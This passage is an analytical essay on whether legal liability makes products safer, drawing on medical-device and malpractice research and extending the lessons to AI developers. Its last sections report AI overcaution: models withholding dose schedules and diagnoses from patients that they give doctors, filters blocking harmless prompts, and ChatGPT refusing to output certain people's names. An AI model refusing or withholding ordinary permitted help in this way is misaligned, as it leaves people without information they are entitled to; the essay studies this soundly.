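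Changes in state law provide a better test than a comparison between companies. Between 1985 and 2005, some American states capped damages for harms such as pain and suffering. In a Cato Institute summary of their 2017 study, Galasso and Luo report that there were about 14% fewer patents on medical instruments where these caps applied.

The proposed explanation for the fall in patents is that caps on malpractice damages changed which devices doctors wanted to buy. With less to fear from a lawsuit, doctors became more willing to use risky devices that help patients a lot, but they had less reason to buy safer devices to protect themselves in court. The fall suggests that doctors' demand for safer devices had encouraged more invention than their fear of risky ones had prevented. The effect was much larger in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopedics, and close to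 zero in dentistry and optics. Patents on nonmedical measuring instruments did not change, which makes it less likely that the states with caps were becoming less inventive in general.

However, the study is mainly about the liability of people who use devices. A manufacturer gains customers when doctors worry about lawsuits, and it does not have to pay the doctors' damages. By analogy, making hospitals pay for mistakes by the AI systems they use could increase demand for safer systems, but the 14% figure is weak evidence of what would happen if the developers had to pay. The study also counts all medical instrument patents, whether or not they concern safety.

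In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) measured safety research more directly, using patents from before and after a series of CT scanner accidents became public. In October 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned hospitals that a Los Angeles medical center had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose. The *New York Times* then ran more than 20 articles about the risks of medical radiation. Galasso and Luo compared patents on controlling radiation with patents on other features of the same kinds of machine. From 2010, each class of radiation-safety patents averaged 1.78 more patents a year than the 1.63 implied by the earlier trend, an increase of about 110%.

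That figure may be too high, because manufacturers could have moved engineers from other features to radiation safety. When Galasso and Luo used other devices for comparison, such as ultrasound machines and artificial joints, they found an increase of 36% to 87%. Applications to sell new radiation imaging devices also rose by about 30%, although that estimate is less certain. The new safety features included simple alerts and a return to an old method of building the image, which was slower and gave poorer pictures but needed far less radiation.

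After the accidents, doctors ordered fewer high-radiation scans, but hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners. Manufacturers could therefore recover the cost of safety research even though people used the machines less. The published version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* reports that large established manufacturers increased their new products significantly more than smaller ones did, as one would expect if the large ones could recover research costs from more customers.

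The law did not change, and the FDA concluded that the manufacturers had not broken its rules. The study therefore shows how companies respond when customers care more about safety, and liability may or may not make customers care more. A fall in demand for dangerous machines could also have reduced innovation overall. In Galasso and Luo's model, innovation increases overall only when existing products are much less safe than current science would allow. This was clearly true of the scanners, which could give eight times the normal dose without any warning. It is less clear for an AI agent whose developer has already used every safeguard it knows of.

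### What companies do during litigation

The later study by Galasso and Luo, a 2024 working paper, examines lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves, using data on 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Patients filed more than 215,000 cases against 16 of these companies, but the cases involved only 28 of 2,089 product categories. In those categories, a company applied to the FDA to sell at least one new device in about 37% of the years when it faced no litigation. During litigation the rate was about 40% lower, or roughly 22%. Competitors in the same category also applied less often, but their decline was half as large.

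Applications returned to their earlier level around the second year after the litigation ended. Companies' patenting showed no decline, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety. Devices introduced during the litigation had fewer reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and those introduced afterwards had fewer still. Galasso and Luo did not know how often doctors used each device, so lower use could explain some of the difference. But injuries and deaths also became a smaller share of all reports, which suggests that the devices were safer, unless doctors had stopped using them on the sickest patients.

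Device launches fell quickly and stayed low until the litigation ended, however long it took. If companies had mainly needed time to make their devices safer, launches should have recovered before the end of the longer cases. Industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that companies launched fewer devices because a plaintiff's lawyer can present a redesign as evidence that the original device was defective. Litigation typically lasted about seven years, so patients may have waited a long time for improvements that companies already knew how to make. Galasso and Luo suggest that a fixed timetable for these cases could shorten the delay.

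A chatbot developer probably could not wait seven years, because its customers would leave for newer models. OpenAI, for instance, launched ChatGPT for Teens while it was defending lawsuits over teenage suicides. A developer might still delay a safeguard if adding it would look like an admission that the earlier version needed one.

The Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic* helps to show that lawsuits caused the decline in new products. The court ruled that patients could not bring most state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices then fell compared with lawsuits over other high-risk devices. Galasso and Luo again found that litigation reduced new products when they used only the variation in litigation that came from this ruling. They found the same when they used the fact that the FDA had kept some injury reports from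 the public.

The decline did not spread to the companies' other products, even closely related ones. The companies introduced slightly more products elsewhere in the same medical specialty. This is strong evidence that one large lawsuit does not stop innovation across a company, at least when the company makes many separate devices. An AI developer, however, may use one model for homework, medical questions and programming, so a lawsuit over one use could delay an update that affects all of them.

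### Spending before anyone sues

These results describe how companies react after patients sue. Companies may also spend more on safety in advance because they expect lawsuits, or decide not to develop a product. Galasso and Luo describe two theoretical papers that show why the effect of expecting lawsuits is hard to predict.

In a 2012 model by Chen and Hua, a company can invest in safety before it sells a product and fix problems afterwards. Raising liability from a low level can reduce the investment before sale, but raising it further increases that investment again. The initial fall is plausible for a chatbot, because liability gives the developer more reason to correct a dangerous behaviour soon after the first reports, which leaves fewer injuries for earlier testing to prevent. Once liability is high enough, even the injuries that happen before the correction may cost the developer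 more than the testing.

Chen and Hua's U-shaped result is compatible with Viscusi and Moore's opposite pattern, in which the effect of liability was positive at first and then turned negative. Viscusi and Moore measured all product research, including work on correcting earlier products, while Chen and Hua's result applies only to safety investment before sale. Their result is probably more relevant to a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers than to an open model. The developer can correct the chatbot for every user at once, but it cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

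Dawid and Muehlheusser (2022) are more pessimistic about strict rules. In their model, stringent liability leads a company to launch later, which leaves fewer sales to pay for safety research. Suppose a safety project costs $90 million and would save a company $20 million for each year the product is sold. The project is worthwhile if the product sells for five years, but not if a two-year delay leaves only three years before a competitor replaces it. The company may then spend less on safety or give up the product. But a delay also postpones any injuries, and a careful developer may use the time to test.

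### When an AI developer sells to other businesses

Many companies build their products on another company's model, so a legislature has to decide which of them should be liable for harm. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyzes a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates fees with the businesses, which can add their own safety training.

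In the basic model, the agencies pay for all accidents. The provider still has a reason to make its AI model safer, because the agencies will pay more for a safer one, but the agencies keep part of the benefit. If the provider could collect only half of the benefit through higher fees, it would reject training that cost $6 million and saved the agencies $10 million, because it would collect only $5 million. Safety spending could therefore be too low even when every agency expects to pay in full for the harm it causes.

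Tsoy then makes the provider liable as well. The benefit of more safety training is proportional to

(V − u) × r

where V is the most that any customer would pay for a unit of the agencies' product, u is the cost per unit that safety training cannot remove, and r is the accident cost per unit that it can reduce. Liability raises r, which makes training more valuable. It can also raise u, which lowers sales.

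If V − u is $100 and r is $2, their product is 200. If liability adds $4 to u and $1 to r, the product becomes 96 × 3 = 288, and safety training is worth 44% more. If it adds $4 to u but only 5 cents to r, the product becomes 96 × 2.05 = 196.8, and training is worth 1.6% less. Liability therefore increases safety spending when it covers accidents that developers know how to prevent, and reduces it when it covers accidents that training could not prevent.

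This gives some support to negligence over strict liability. If courts applied negligence accurately, a careful provider would not pay for unpreventable accidents, so those accidents would not reduce its sales. But if the accidents are serious enough, fewer sales may still be better for society, even if they lead to less safety research.

The model is less useful for judging very heavy liability, because Tsoy's approximation leaves out catastrophes and requires accident costs to be small compared with the value of the product. That requirement is why the decrease in the example is so slight.

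Moving liability from one company to another has no effect on safety in Tsoy's model. If a travel agency pays the provider a fee of $10 and expects to pay $3 in damages, a law that moves $2 of those damages to the provider raises the fee to $12. The agency's total cost remains $13, and both companies spend the same amount on safety. This result holds only if agencies know how safe the AI model is when they negotiate the fee, and in practice they may have little idea.

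The effect of liability on safety spending can depend on who is liable and whether customers can observe how safe the product is. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to help choose a treatment and can take time to check its answer for hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. The developer can pay to make the system more accurate, but the doctor cannot see whether it has done so. If the doctor is liable for any harm, the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it cannot charge more for an improvement its customers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it does invest, but the doctor usually has less reason to check the answers. If the doctor could observe the system's accuracy, making the doctor liable would give both of them the right incentives.

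Publishing reliable test results could therefore give developers some of the same incentive to improve accuracy as liability does. De Chiara and colleagues assume that developers have no reason other than liability to improve accuracy. That assumption is too strong for popular chatbots, because customers can compare them and switch if one makes too many mistakes. The assumption fits a specialised medical system better, since few outsiders may have tested it.

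When doctors check the system's answers, the developer can also have less incentive to make it reliable. Suppose an operation would harm 30% of patients, at a cost of $200,000 each. In the model, an unreliable answer is no better than a coin toss, so it recommends the operation half the time. Making the system reliable for one more patient in a hundred would save a liable developer an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.3 × $200,000 = $300 per patient. If the doctor catches 80% of unreliable answers, the saving is only $60. If doctors get better at catching mistakes, the developer could therefore make the system less accurate than it should be.

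De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best liability rule can change as the technology improves. When a system is moderately accurate, making the doctor liable may be better because the doctor's checks prevent a lot of harm. Once the system is accurate enough that checking is no longer worth the time, the developer should be liable, because only the developer can reduce the remaining mistakes.

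A compromise would make the developer liable only if the doctor had checked the answer. Doctors might then check unnecessarily to avoid liability, and would need a way to prove they had checked. Once the system was accurate enough that doctors stopped checking, the developer would escape liability and have no reason to improve it further. Splitting the damages between the developer and the doctor would avoid that problem, but each would have a weaker incentive than if they paid in full.

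### What is missing for AI developers

None of these studies measures how much AI developers spend on safety. The work by Tsoy and by De Chiara and colleagues is theoretical, and the other evidence comes from manufacturers in the 1980s and from medical devices. To learn whether liability changes what AI developers spend, researchers would need several years of figures from before and after a change in the law. OpenAI and Character.AI changed their products for teenagers while facing lawsuits, but these changes don't show whether the companies spent more on safety in total or moved money from work on other risks.

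Even a company willing to publish its safety spending would have trouble deciding what to include. Training on human feedback can make a chatbot both less toxic and more helpful, so an accountant could reasonably count all of its cost as safety spending, or very little of it. Checking users' ages may protect children, but it may also protect the company from lawsuits without making the chatbot any safer. Patents would be a poor substitute for spending figures, because developers publish some safety methods freely and keep others secret.

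A fair comparison would also be hard to find. Galasso and Luo could compare devices that attracted lawsuits with devices that did not. But an AI developer often trains one model for customers everywhere, so if the EU's revised directive leads it to do more safety training, Americans will probably get the safer model too. Comparing Europe with the United States could then wrongly suggest that the directive had no effect. Researchers would do better to study safeguards that a developer can set separately for each country. For example, they could ask the same chatbot the same questions about self-harm from European and American accounts, before and after the directive takes effect. This test would miss any increase in spending that did not change the answers, but it would at least show whether European users were getting better protection.

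## What defensive medicine shows

Researchers can compare doctors who face different liability rules, but they have no such comparison for AI developers. American states have changed their malpractice laws many times since the 1970s, and one large group of patients cannot sue at all. Much of this research is about defensive medicine, which is care that a doctor gives or withholds mainly to avoid a lawsuit. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* (Quinn, Chung and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that defensive medicine costs the United States $55 billion a year.

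*Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black, 2017) divides defensive medicine into assurance and avoidance. A doctor practises assurance by ordering a brain scan for an ordinary headache in case a jury later asks why there was no scan. A surgeon who turns away a frail patient because the operation might go wrong is practising avoidance. Lighter liability should reduce both, so it could lead to fewer scans but more operations, and total spending could rise or fall.

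### Why uncertainty can lead to too much care

If doctors knew exactly what care courts considered reasonable, they could avoid negligence by providing that care and no more. In 1986 Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed how this changes when the standard is uncertain. Suppose a clinic receives a fixed fee for each patient with chest pain and pays $100 for each test it orders.

| Tests | Cost of tests | Expected harm | Cost plus harm | Clinic's cost if courts always require two tests | Clinic's cost if courts are somewhat unpredictable | Clinic's cost if courts are very unpredictable |
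|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $800 | $800 | $800 | $800 | $400 |
| 1 | $100 | $450 | $550 | $550 | $505 | $303 |
| 2 | $200 | $300 | $500 | $200 | $350 | $320 |
| 3 | $300 | $220 | $520 | $300 | $322 | $377 |

In this example, two tests are best for society, and a clinic that knows courts require two will order two. When courts are somewhat unpredictable, an injured patient's chance of winning is 100% if the clinic ordered no tests, 90% if it ordered one, 50% if it ordered two and 10% if it ordered three. The third test prevents only $80 of harm, but it cuts the clinic's expected damages from $150 to $22, so the clinic orders it.

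More uncertainty can have the opposite effect. In the last column, running three tests lowers the patient's chance of winning only from 50% to 35%. Tests give the clinic so little legal protection that it orders just one.

### Patients who cannot sue

The best evidence on what doctors do without liability comes from the US Military Health System. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over careless treatment in a military hospital, but their families can. Everyone can sue over treatment in a civilian hospital. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber used these differences to estimate the effect of immunity.

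Military hospitals might treat all their patients more cheaply than civilian hospitals do, so Frakes and Gruber corrected for this using patients who can sue wherever they are treated. If those patients cost 3% less on a base than off it, and active-duty patients cost 8% less, the effect of immunity would be the 5-percentage-point difference. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to civilian hospitals where they could sue.

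*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (NBER, 2018) describes records covering nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Under both methods of analysis, immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5%. Patients who could not sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable increase in deaths or readmissions.

The 5% may be too low, because a doctor who treats both personnel and their families probably keeps the same habits with both. The finding of no harm is less secure. Active-duty patients tend to be healthier than the general public and seldom die in hospital, so the missing tests could have caused harm too rare to detect. NBER also notes that military doctors are more likely than others to receive a salary. Doctors paid for each test might keep ordering tests even if nobody could sue them.

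A later study of births in the same military system found that immunity increased caesarean sections and had no detectable effect on the health of mothers or babies, according to *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026). The increase was surprising because doctors and midwives often name caesareans as an example of defensive medicine, which immunity should reduce. But a caesarean can also go wrong, so fear of a lawsuit may prevent some of these operations and cause others. Across all the research Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed on caesareans and other intensive birth procedures, limits on liability reduced the procedures in 10 results, increased them in 10, and had no clear effect in 30.

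### What happened when states capped damages

Many states have capped awards for pain and suffering in the hope of making medicine cheaper. In the best-known studies in favour of caps, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan examined the hospital bills of older heart patients in the 1980s. They found that caps and similar reforms reduced spending by 4–5% over the following year without worsening outcomes. The Congressional Budget Office at first found a 5.2% fall in Medicare's hospital spending, but its estimate shrank to a statistically insignificant 1.6% after it accounted for earlier hospital prices.

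Studies of newer caps give less reason to expect savings. Moghtaderi and colleagues compared nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005 with 20 states that had none, using records of about 2 million Medicare patients a year. After the caps, doctors ordered more cardiac stress tests and probably more CT and MRI scans, with most estimated increases around 4–6%. Medicare's spending on physicians' services also appeared to rise by 2–4%. But doctors performed no more stent and bypass operations, and possibly fewer, and deaths did not change.

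A companion study of heart patients suggests why tests increased. Doctors can examine the heart with a stress test, often on a treadmill, or with catheterization, a more invasive but more precise test in which they thread a tube into the heart. After the caps, doctors used catheterization less often as the first test and were much less likely to order it after a stress test. They seem to have become more willing to accept some doubt about the diagnosis. Someone who counted only stress tests would wrongly conclude that the caps had made doctors more defensive.

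Other researchers have looked for defensive medicine in decisions where doctors have a lot of discretion. Quinn and colleagues studied 234,750 emergency visits by people who had fainted but had no sign of a serious illness. Hospitals admitted about 19% of them. The admission rate was 6.7 percentage points higher for each additional paid malpractice claim per 100,000 residents in a state. Claims had no apparent connection with admissions for appendicitis, where doctors have little choice.

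That contrast is less convincing than it looks. The study included only 2,029 appendicitis patients, and the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for fainting. The study also compared each state with itself over time, while new guidelines were discouraging unnecessary admissions. If claims were falling in the same years for other reasons, the drop in claims could appear to have caused the drop in admissions.

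There is also some evidence of avoidance. Chen, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *State medical malpractice laws and utilization of surgical treatment*, found that older patients with a torn shoulder tendon were less likely to have surgery in states with laws that favour plaintiffs. The rate was 9 percentage points lower where patients can recover damages even if they were mostly at fault than where any fault on their part defeats the claim. On average, about 20% of patients had the operation. However, only four states and Washington, D.C., had the rule that any fault defeats the claim, and surgeons there may differ from those elsewhere for reasons unrelated to the law. Caps on damages for pain and suffering had no clear association with surgery.

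### Does liability make patients safer?

If liability prevents injuries, there should be more injuries after a state caps damages. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that certain non-fatal hospital injuries did increase. According to Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an early draft for the online law journal Jotwell, they compared Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, with 26 states that did not. In that draft, preventable injuries rose by 10–15%.

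The increase was gradual and appeared in all five states and across many kinds of injury, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Zabinski and Black identified injuries from billing records, which miss many of them, and they acknowledged that some other change in health care might have caused the increase. Their result does not necessarily conflict with the military study, because they also found no clear rise in deaths and concluded that most of the additional mistakes were not serious enough to kill.

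Most other studies have found no such benefit from liability. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, some of which measured more than one outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability | Limited or partial evidence of an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, excluding obstetric care | 20 | 15 | 5 |
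| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as injuries and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Sage and Underhill mostly agreed in an editorial published with the review, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), but pointed out a problem with the underlying studies. Twenty-one of the 37 studies measured liability partly by the number or cost of claims or by insurance premiums, all of which can rise because doctors are careless. Suppose lawsuits lead a dangerous hospital to cut its injuries from 40 a year to 20, while a safe hospital that nobody sues has 10. Comparing the two would associate lawsuits with more injuries, even though the lawsuits had prevented 20 a year.

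Studies of changes in the law avoid this problem, but they could miss a real effect if they average small reforms with larger ones. Sage and Underhill note that doctors often don't know the law in their own state, so a small reform may not affect what they do.

Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and are more favourable to caps. They conclude that caps generally reduce treatment and spending, except on diagnosis and childbirth, without harming patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association helped fund their work, and hospitals benefit from caps. But Courtemanche and Garuccio report the evidence against their conclusion, including Zabinski and Black's study and another that found more deaths from medical complications. They also acknowledge that a study may find no effect because its estimates are too imprecise.

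Liability may also do little for patients because doctors bear so little of the cost of negligence. According to Engstrom, only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six valid claims receives nothing. On those figures, a negligent injury that costs a patient $300,000 leads to an average payment of 0.02 × 5/6 × $300,000 = $5,000. An insurer usually pays this, and the doctor's premium seldom depends on the doctor's own record. In the terms used for AI developers, these doctors are severely underdeterred, yet they order tests to avoid lawsuits.

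One reason is that insurance does not cover everything a doctor fears. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that 31% of American doctors have been sued at some point. More than 70% of those cases end without a payment, but even an unsuccessful case can take up a lot of the doctor's time and damage their reputation, and a cap on damages does not address either harm.

The content of the legal standard may matter more than the size of the damages. In *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found evidence that care improved in places where it had been poor when states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard, but no evidence that care got worse when states capped damages. We would expect this if some doctors respond to being told what good care requires but take little notice of how much a court might award.

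### What clinicians say about their motives

In many surveys, 80–90% of doctors say they practise defensive medicine. *Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 studies based mainly on interviews with doctors, midwives and nurses. Many interviewees agreed that fear of lawsuits and complaints was widespread, but few could name treatments other than caesareans that they had given for that reason. They mentioned tests more often, and excessive record-keeping most often.

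Clinicians feared lawsuits, but they also feared missing a serious illness, losing the support of colleagues and disappointing patients who demanded a test. Two Danish family doctors agreed that the thought of overlooking something disastrous made them play safe, and one added that this had "nothing to do with the complaints". If a doctor orders a scan for that reason, lighter liability will not prevent it. The scan may not be excessive either, since whether a test is defensive medicine or reasonable caution is often a matter of judgement.

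Only one of the 17 studies was American, and ten concerned childbirth. American doctors may think about lawsuits more often than British doctors because they are more likely to buy their own malpractice insurance. The military study is better evidence of how much liability matters because it compared how doctors treated different patients instead of asking them to explain their decisions, which people don't always do well. But the interviews are a good reason not to attribute every unnecessary test to liability.

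### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI developer would probably respond to a change in the law more strongly than doctors do. A large developer has lawyers who follow new legislation, and it may have to pay much of any award itself. The many studies that found no effect on patients are therefore weak evidence that heavier liability would fail to make AI safer. For the same reason, liability could produce much more extra caution in AI than the 5% in the military study.

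Doctors and AI developers also have different financial incentives. American doctors often earn money from the extra tests that protect them in court. A developer pays for an extra safety check and may earn nothing from it, so it has less reason than a doctor to add checks that do little good. But refusing a free user's question can save the developer money. A chatbot that withholds medical information is therefore more like a surgeon who turns away a frail patient than a doctor who orders too many scans.

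Developers do have one cheap form of assurance, which is telling people to see a doctor. Suppose 10 million people a year ask a chatbot about a headache, and the developer adds a rule to recommend a medical appointment. If the rule leads 2% of them to make one, at $150 each, the developer pays almost nothing, but patients and their insurers pay $30 million a year for the 200,000 appointments. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the rule is excessive when it prevents fewer than three deaths a year and has no other benefit.

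An overcautious doctor affects a few thousand patients, who can get a second opinion, while an AI developer's overcautious rule can affect millions of people at once. But the developer can test the rule on a sample of conversations and correct it everywhere within days, whereas a habit shared by hundreds of thousands of doctors may last for years.

Courts are also less predictable for AI developers than for doctors. They judge doctors by the standards of the medical profession, and some of the clinicians in Lorenc and colleagues' review described guidelines as a "safety net" against lawsuits. AI developers have no equally settled standards. They are closer to the clinic in the chest-pain example that faces unpredictable courts and may order three tests or only one. Clearer standards could help in either case, if they require the right precautions.

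An AI developer is probably more like a hospital than a doctor. Sage and Underhill argue that most medical errors have organisational causes, and that making hospitals responsible would improve care more than suing individual doctors. Mello and colleagues also support this idea. A hospital can change how it labels drugs or hands patients over between shifts, much as a developer can retrain a model after it gives dangerous advice. But most malpractice research concerns a system built around individual doctors and their insurance, so it provides little evidence of how much safer hospitals would become if they had to pay.

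## Whether liability makes AI models refuse too much

A developer has to turn its lawyers' caution into rules, training or software. The mildest tool is a usage policy, which limits what customers may do with the model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), for example, restrict the use of its models for automating high-stakes medical and legal decisions without human review. A policy alone does not stop the model from answering. Refusal training goes further by rewarding the model for declining certain requests, but the model may then also decline harmless requests that look similar. Filters are separate programs that check the user's message before the model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it. A developer can also route a sensitive chat, such as one about self-harm, to a more cautious model.

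Users usually can't tell whether a filter or the model itself stopped an answer. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, separated the two using data that AI providers return with each response. Out of 7,664 test prompts, Anthropic's filter stopped 794 meant for Claude Opus 5, including 517 harmless ones, and the model itself refused another 790. A company can add a filter soon after receiving a lawyer's letter, but changing how the model itself responds takes more training.

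AI models sometimes withhold help without openly refusing. Someone who asks how to cope with a panic attack, for example, might get only a hotline number, which may not help much. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and clinicians experience refusals in mental health chats, also counts replies that steer the user to a different topic.

### Answers for patients and for doctors

David Gringras, a physician at Harvard's school of public health, built *IatroBench* (2026) to test what AI models leave out of their answers. Six models each answered 60 clinical scenarios ten times, producing 3,600 responses. Forty-four of the scenarios form 22 pairs, in which a patient and a doctor ask about the same problem. In one pair, a patient who has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years has ten days of pills left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Stopping suddenly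 can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five graded responses, but gave a psychiatrist one every time.

Gringras had another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, score omissions from 0, where the user has a workable way forward, to 4, where the model being tested refuses to engage. Two physicians graded 100 of the responses and agreed with Gemini at least about as closely as with each other. Answers to patients scored 0.22 points worse than answers to doctors (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.36). That gap excludes GPT-5.2, which returned blank responses to a third of the doctors' questions, nearly always after using up its output allowance.

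The average is misleading because most of the gap came from one model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its gap was 0.83, while the other four averaged about 0.07. Llama 4 also gave doctors poor answers, and Gringras had ranked it as the least safety-trained of the six, so excessive caution does not obviously explain its gap. Scores from two other AI judges gave overall gaps of 0.16 and 0.07, both small enough to be due to chance.

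A second measure fits the theory better. For each scenario, Gringras listed six to eight things a good response should do and marked the ones likely to conflict with safety training, such as giving a dose schedule. Models did 68.9% of the marked things when answering patients and 82.0% when answering doctors, a difference of 13.1 percentage points. For the rest, such as warning against stopping suddenly, the difference was 1.7 points. But these figures cover eight pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded all the responses, including its own. The two questions in a pair also differed in their wording and clinical details, so the models were not reacting only to who was asking.

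The two AI judges, Opus and Gemini, disagreed widely about omissions. Opus found at least a minor omission in 551 of the responses that both scored, and Gemini gave 86.6% of those a perfect score. One reason is that Gemini's instructions limited the score to 1 if the response offered any concrete way forward, so a refusal that sent the patient to an emergency department counted as nearly harmless. The physicians followed the same instructions, so their agreement with Gemini shows that it applied the rule properly but doesn't show whether the rule was good.

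The alprazolam refusals may not have been over-refusal either. Opus warned the patient about stopping suddenly, listed symptoms that could need emergency care and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. No guideline supports the ten-day schedule in the benchmark's reference answer. A developer with no fear of lawsuits might still want a doctor to supervise the patient.

### Liability for withheld information

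Gringras argues in *Defensive AI* that withholding medical information can itself make a developer liable. American law doesn't usually require anyone to help a stranger. But under section 323 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person who starts giving help that someone else needs for their safety must take reasonable care. If careless help increases the danger, or the other person comes to harm by relying on it, the helper can be liable.

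In Gringras's example, a woman asks a chatbot about headaches, worsening peripheral vision and weight loss. If a doctor asked, the chatbot would name a pituitary tumour as a main concern and recommend a scan. But it tells the woman that screens cause eye strain and that she could see her doctor if the symptoms continue, so she stops worrying. Gringras compares this with *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.*, a 1935 New York case about a woman who fell ill in a department store. Staff moved her to the store's infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store had no duty to treat her, but moving her kept her away from people who might have called an ambulance.

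The woman with the headaches would have good evidence. Her lawyer could read the whole conversation, then ask the model the same question while posing as a doctor. Gringras thinks the answer given to the doctor would also satisfy the test for a design defect, because it proves that a better design already exists.

A court could plausibly accept this argument when a chatbot falsely reassures someone, but the argument seems much weaker when the model openly refuses. When Opus told the alprazolam patient "I won't give you a self-taper schedule", it gave the patient no reason to stop looking for help. Gringras accepts that the duty covers only the help a company has chosen to give, so a developer could limit its liability by having the model say clearly what it will not do. The doctor's version is also weaker evidence than he suggests. It shows that the model can produce the answer, but a doctor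 can spot a wrong dose that a patient might miss, so the court would still have to ask whether giving patients the answer would make them safer.

Plaintiffs would also have difficulty proving causation. Gringras cites *Hamil v. Bashline*, a 1978 Pennsylvania case, for the view that a plaintiff need only show an increased risk. That decision lets a jury infer causation from an increased risk, but the jury must still find that the risk contributed to the injury. Some states also compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. In a 1983 Washington state case, a late diagnosis had reduced a man's chance of survival from 39% to 25%, and the court allowed a claim for the difference.

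One pending suit involves something close to false reassurance. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's claim that dangerous and inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Because he says the advice was wrong, not just incomplete, he may not need Gringras's theory to win.

Even if courts accepted the theory, it might not change what developers do. Suppose a full answer to a medical question would injure 10 people a year and save 40 others from injury, and each injury costs $1 million. Of the people injured by the answer, 20% recover damages, but only 1% of the people injured because they did not get it do. Answering then costs the developer $2 million a year and withholding costs $400,000, so the developer withholds the answer, although giving it would prevent a net 30 injuries. Suits over withheld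 information would reverse that decision only if more than 5% of the 40 victims recovered damages.

The developer could also avoid liability under section 323 by having the model refuse to discuss the subject at all, because the section applies only to someone who has started to help. A successful suit over false reassurance might therefore lead to more refusals. A refusal could still be better for the woman with the headaches, who might see a doctor sooner if the chatbot told her nothing.

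Some claims push developers towards refusal more directly. Two CBS News reports from 2026, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* and *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, cover cases in which plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of giving medical advice without a licence. Giving a more complete answer would not be a defence to that accusation.

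### Blocked names and rules on advice

The clearest example of a legal threat causing refusals came in late 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to produce certain people's names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was actually the whistleblower. Another was Jonathan Turley, a law professor who, according to 404 Media, complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a hard-coded filter cut off the answer whatever the user was asking about. OpenAI later unblocked one name, David Mayer, but TechSpot listed five that still stopped the chatbot.

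The law professor Eugene Volokh had expected something similar. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he warned that if AI companies were liable for negligent defamation, they would limit answers that mention real people, including accurate ones. The filter refused too much, because it blocked true statements as well as false ones about these people and anyone who shared their names. It was also very narrow. It affected only the consumer ChatGPT apps, so programmers using OpenAI's models in their own software could still get answers about the same people (Willison, 2024).

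OpenAI's legal motive for blocking a name is clearest in Hood's case. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* accused the journalist Benj Edwards of falsely claiming to know why OpenAI had blocked the names. Edwards replied in the comments that the filter dated from April 2023, after a settlement with Hood. That does not establish the reason for every other name, and OpenAI may have blocked some to avoid embarrassment or because it thought the complaints were fair.

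After OpenAI updated its usage policies on 29 October 2025, many people thought it had stopped ChatGPT from giving medical and legal advice. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, responded, "Model behavior remains unchanged," according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that OpenAI said it made the update to have one set of policies for all its products. The rule that caused the alarm bars users from getting tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is involved. PPC Land reported that the rule was already in the company's terms in March 2025.

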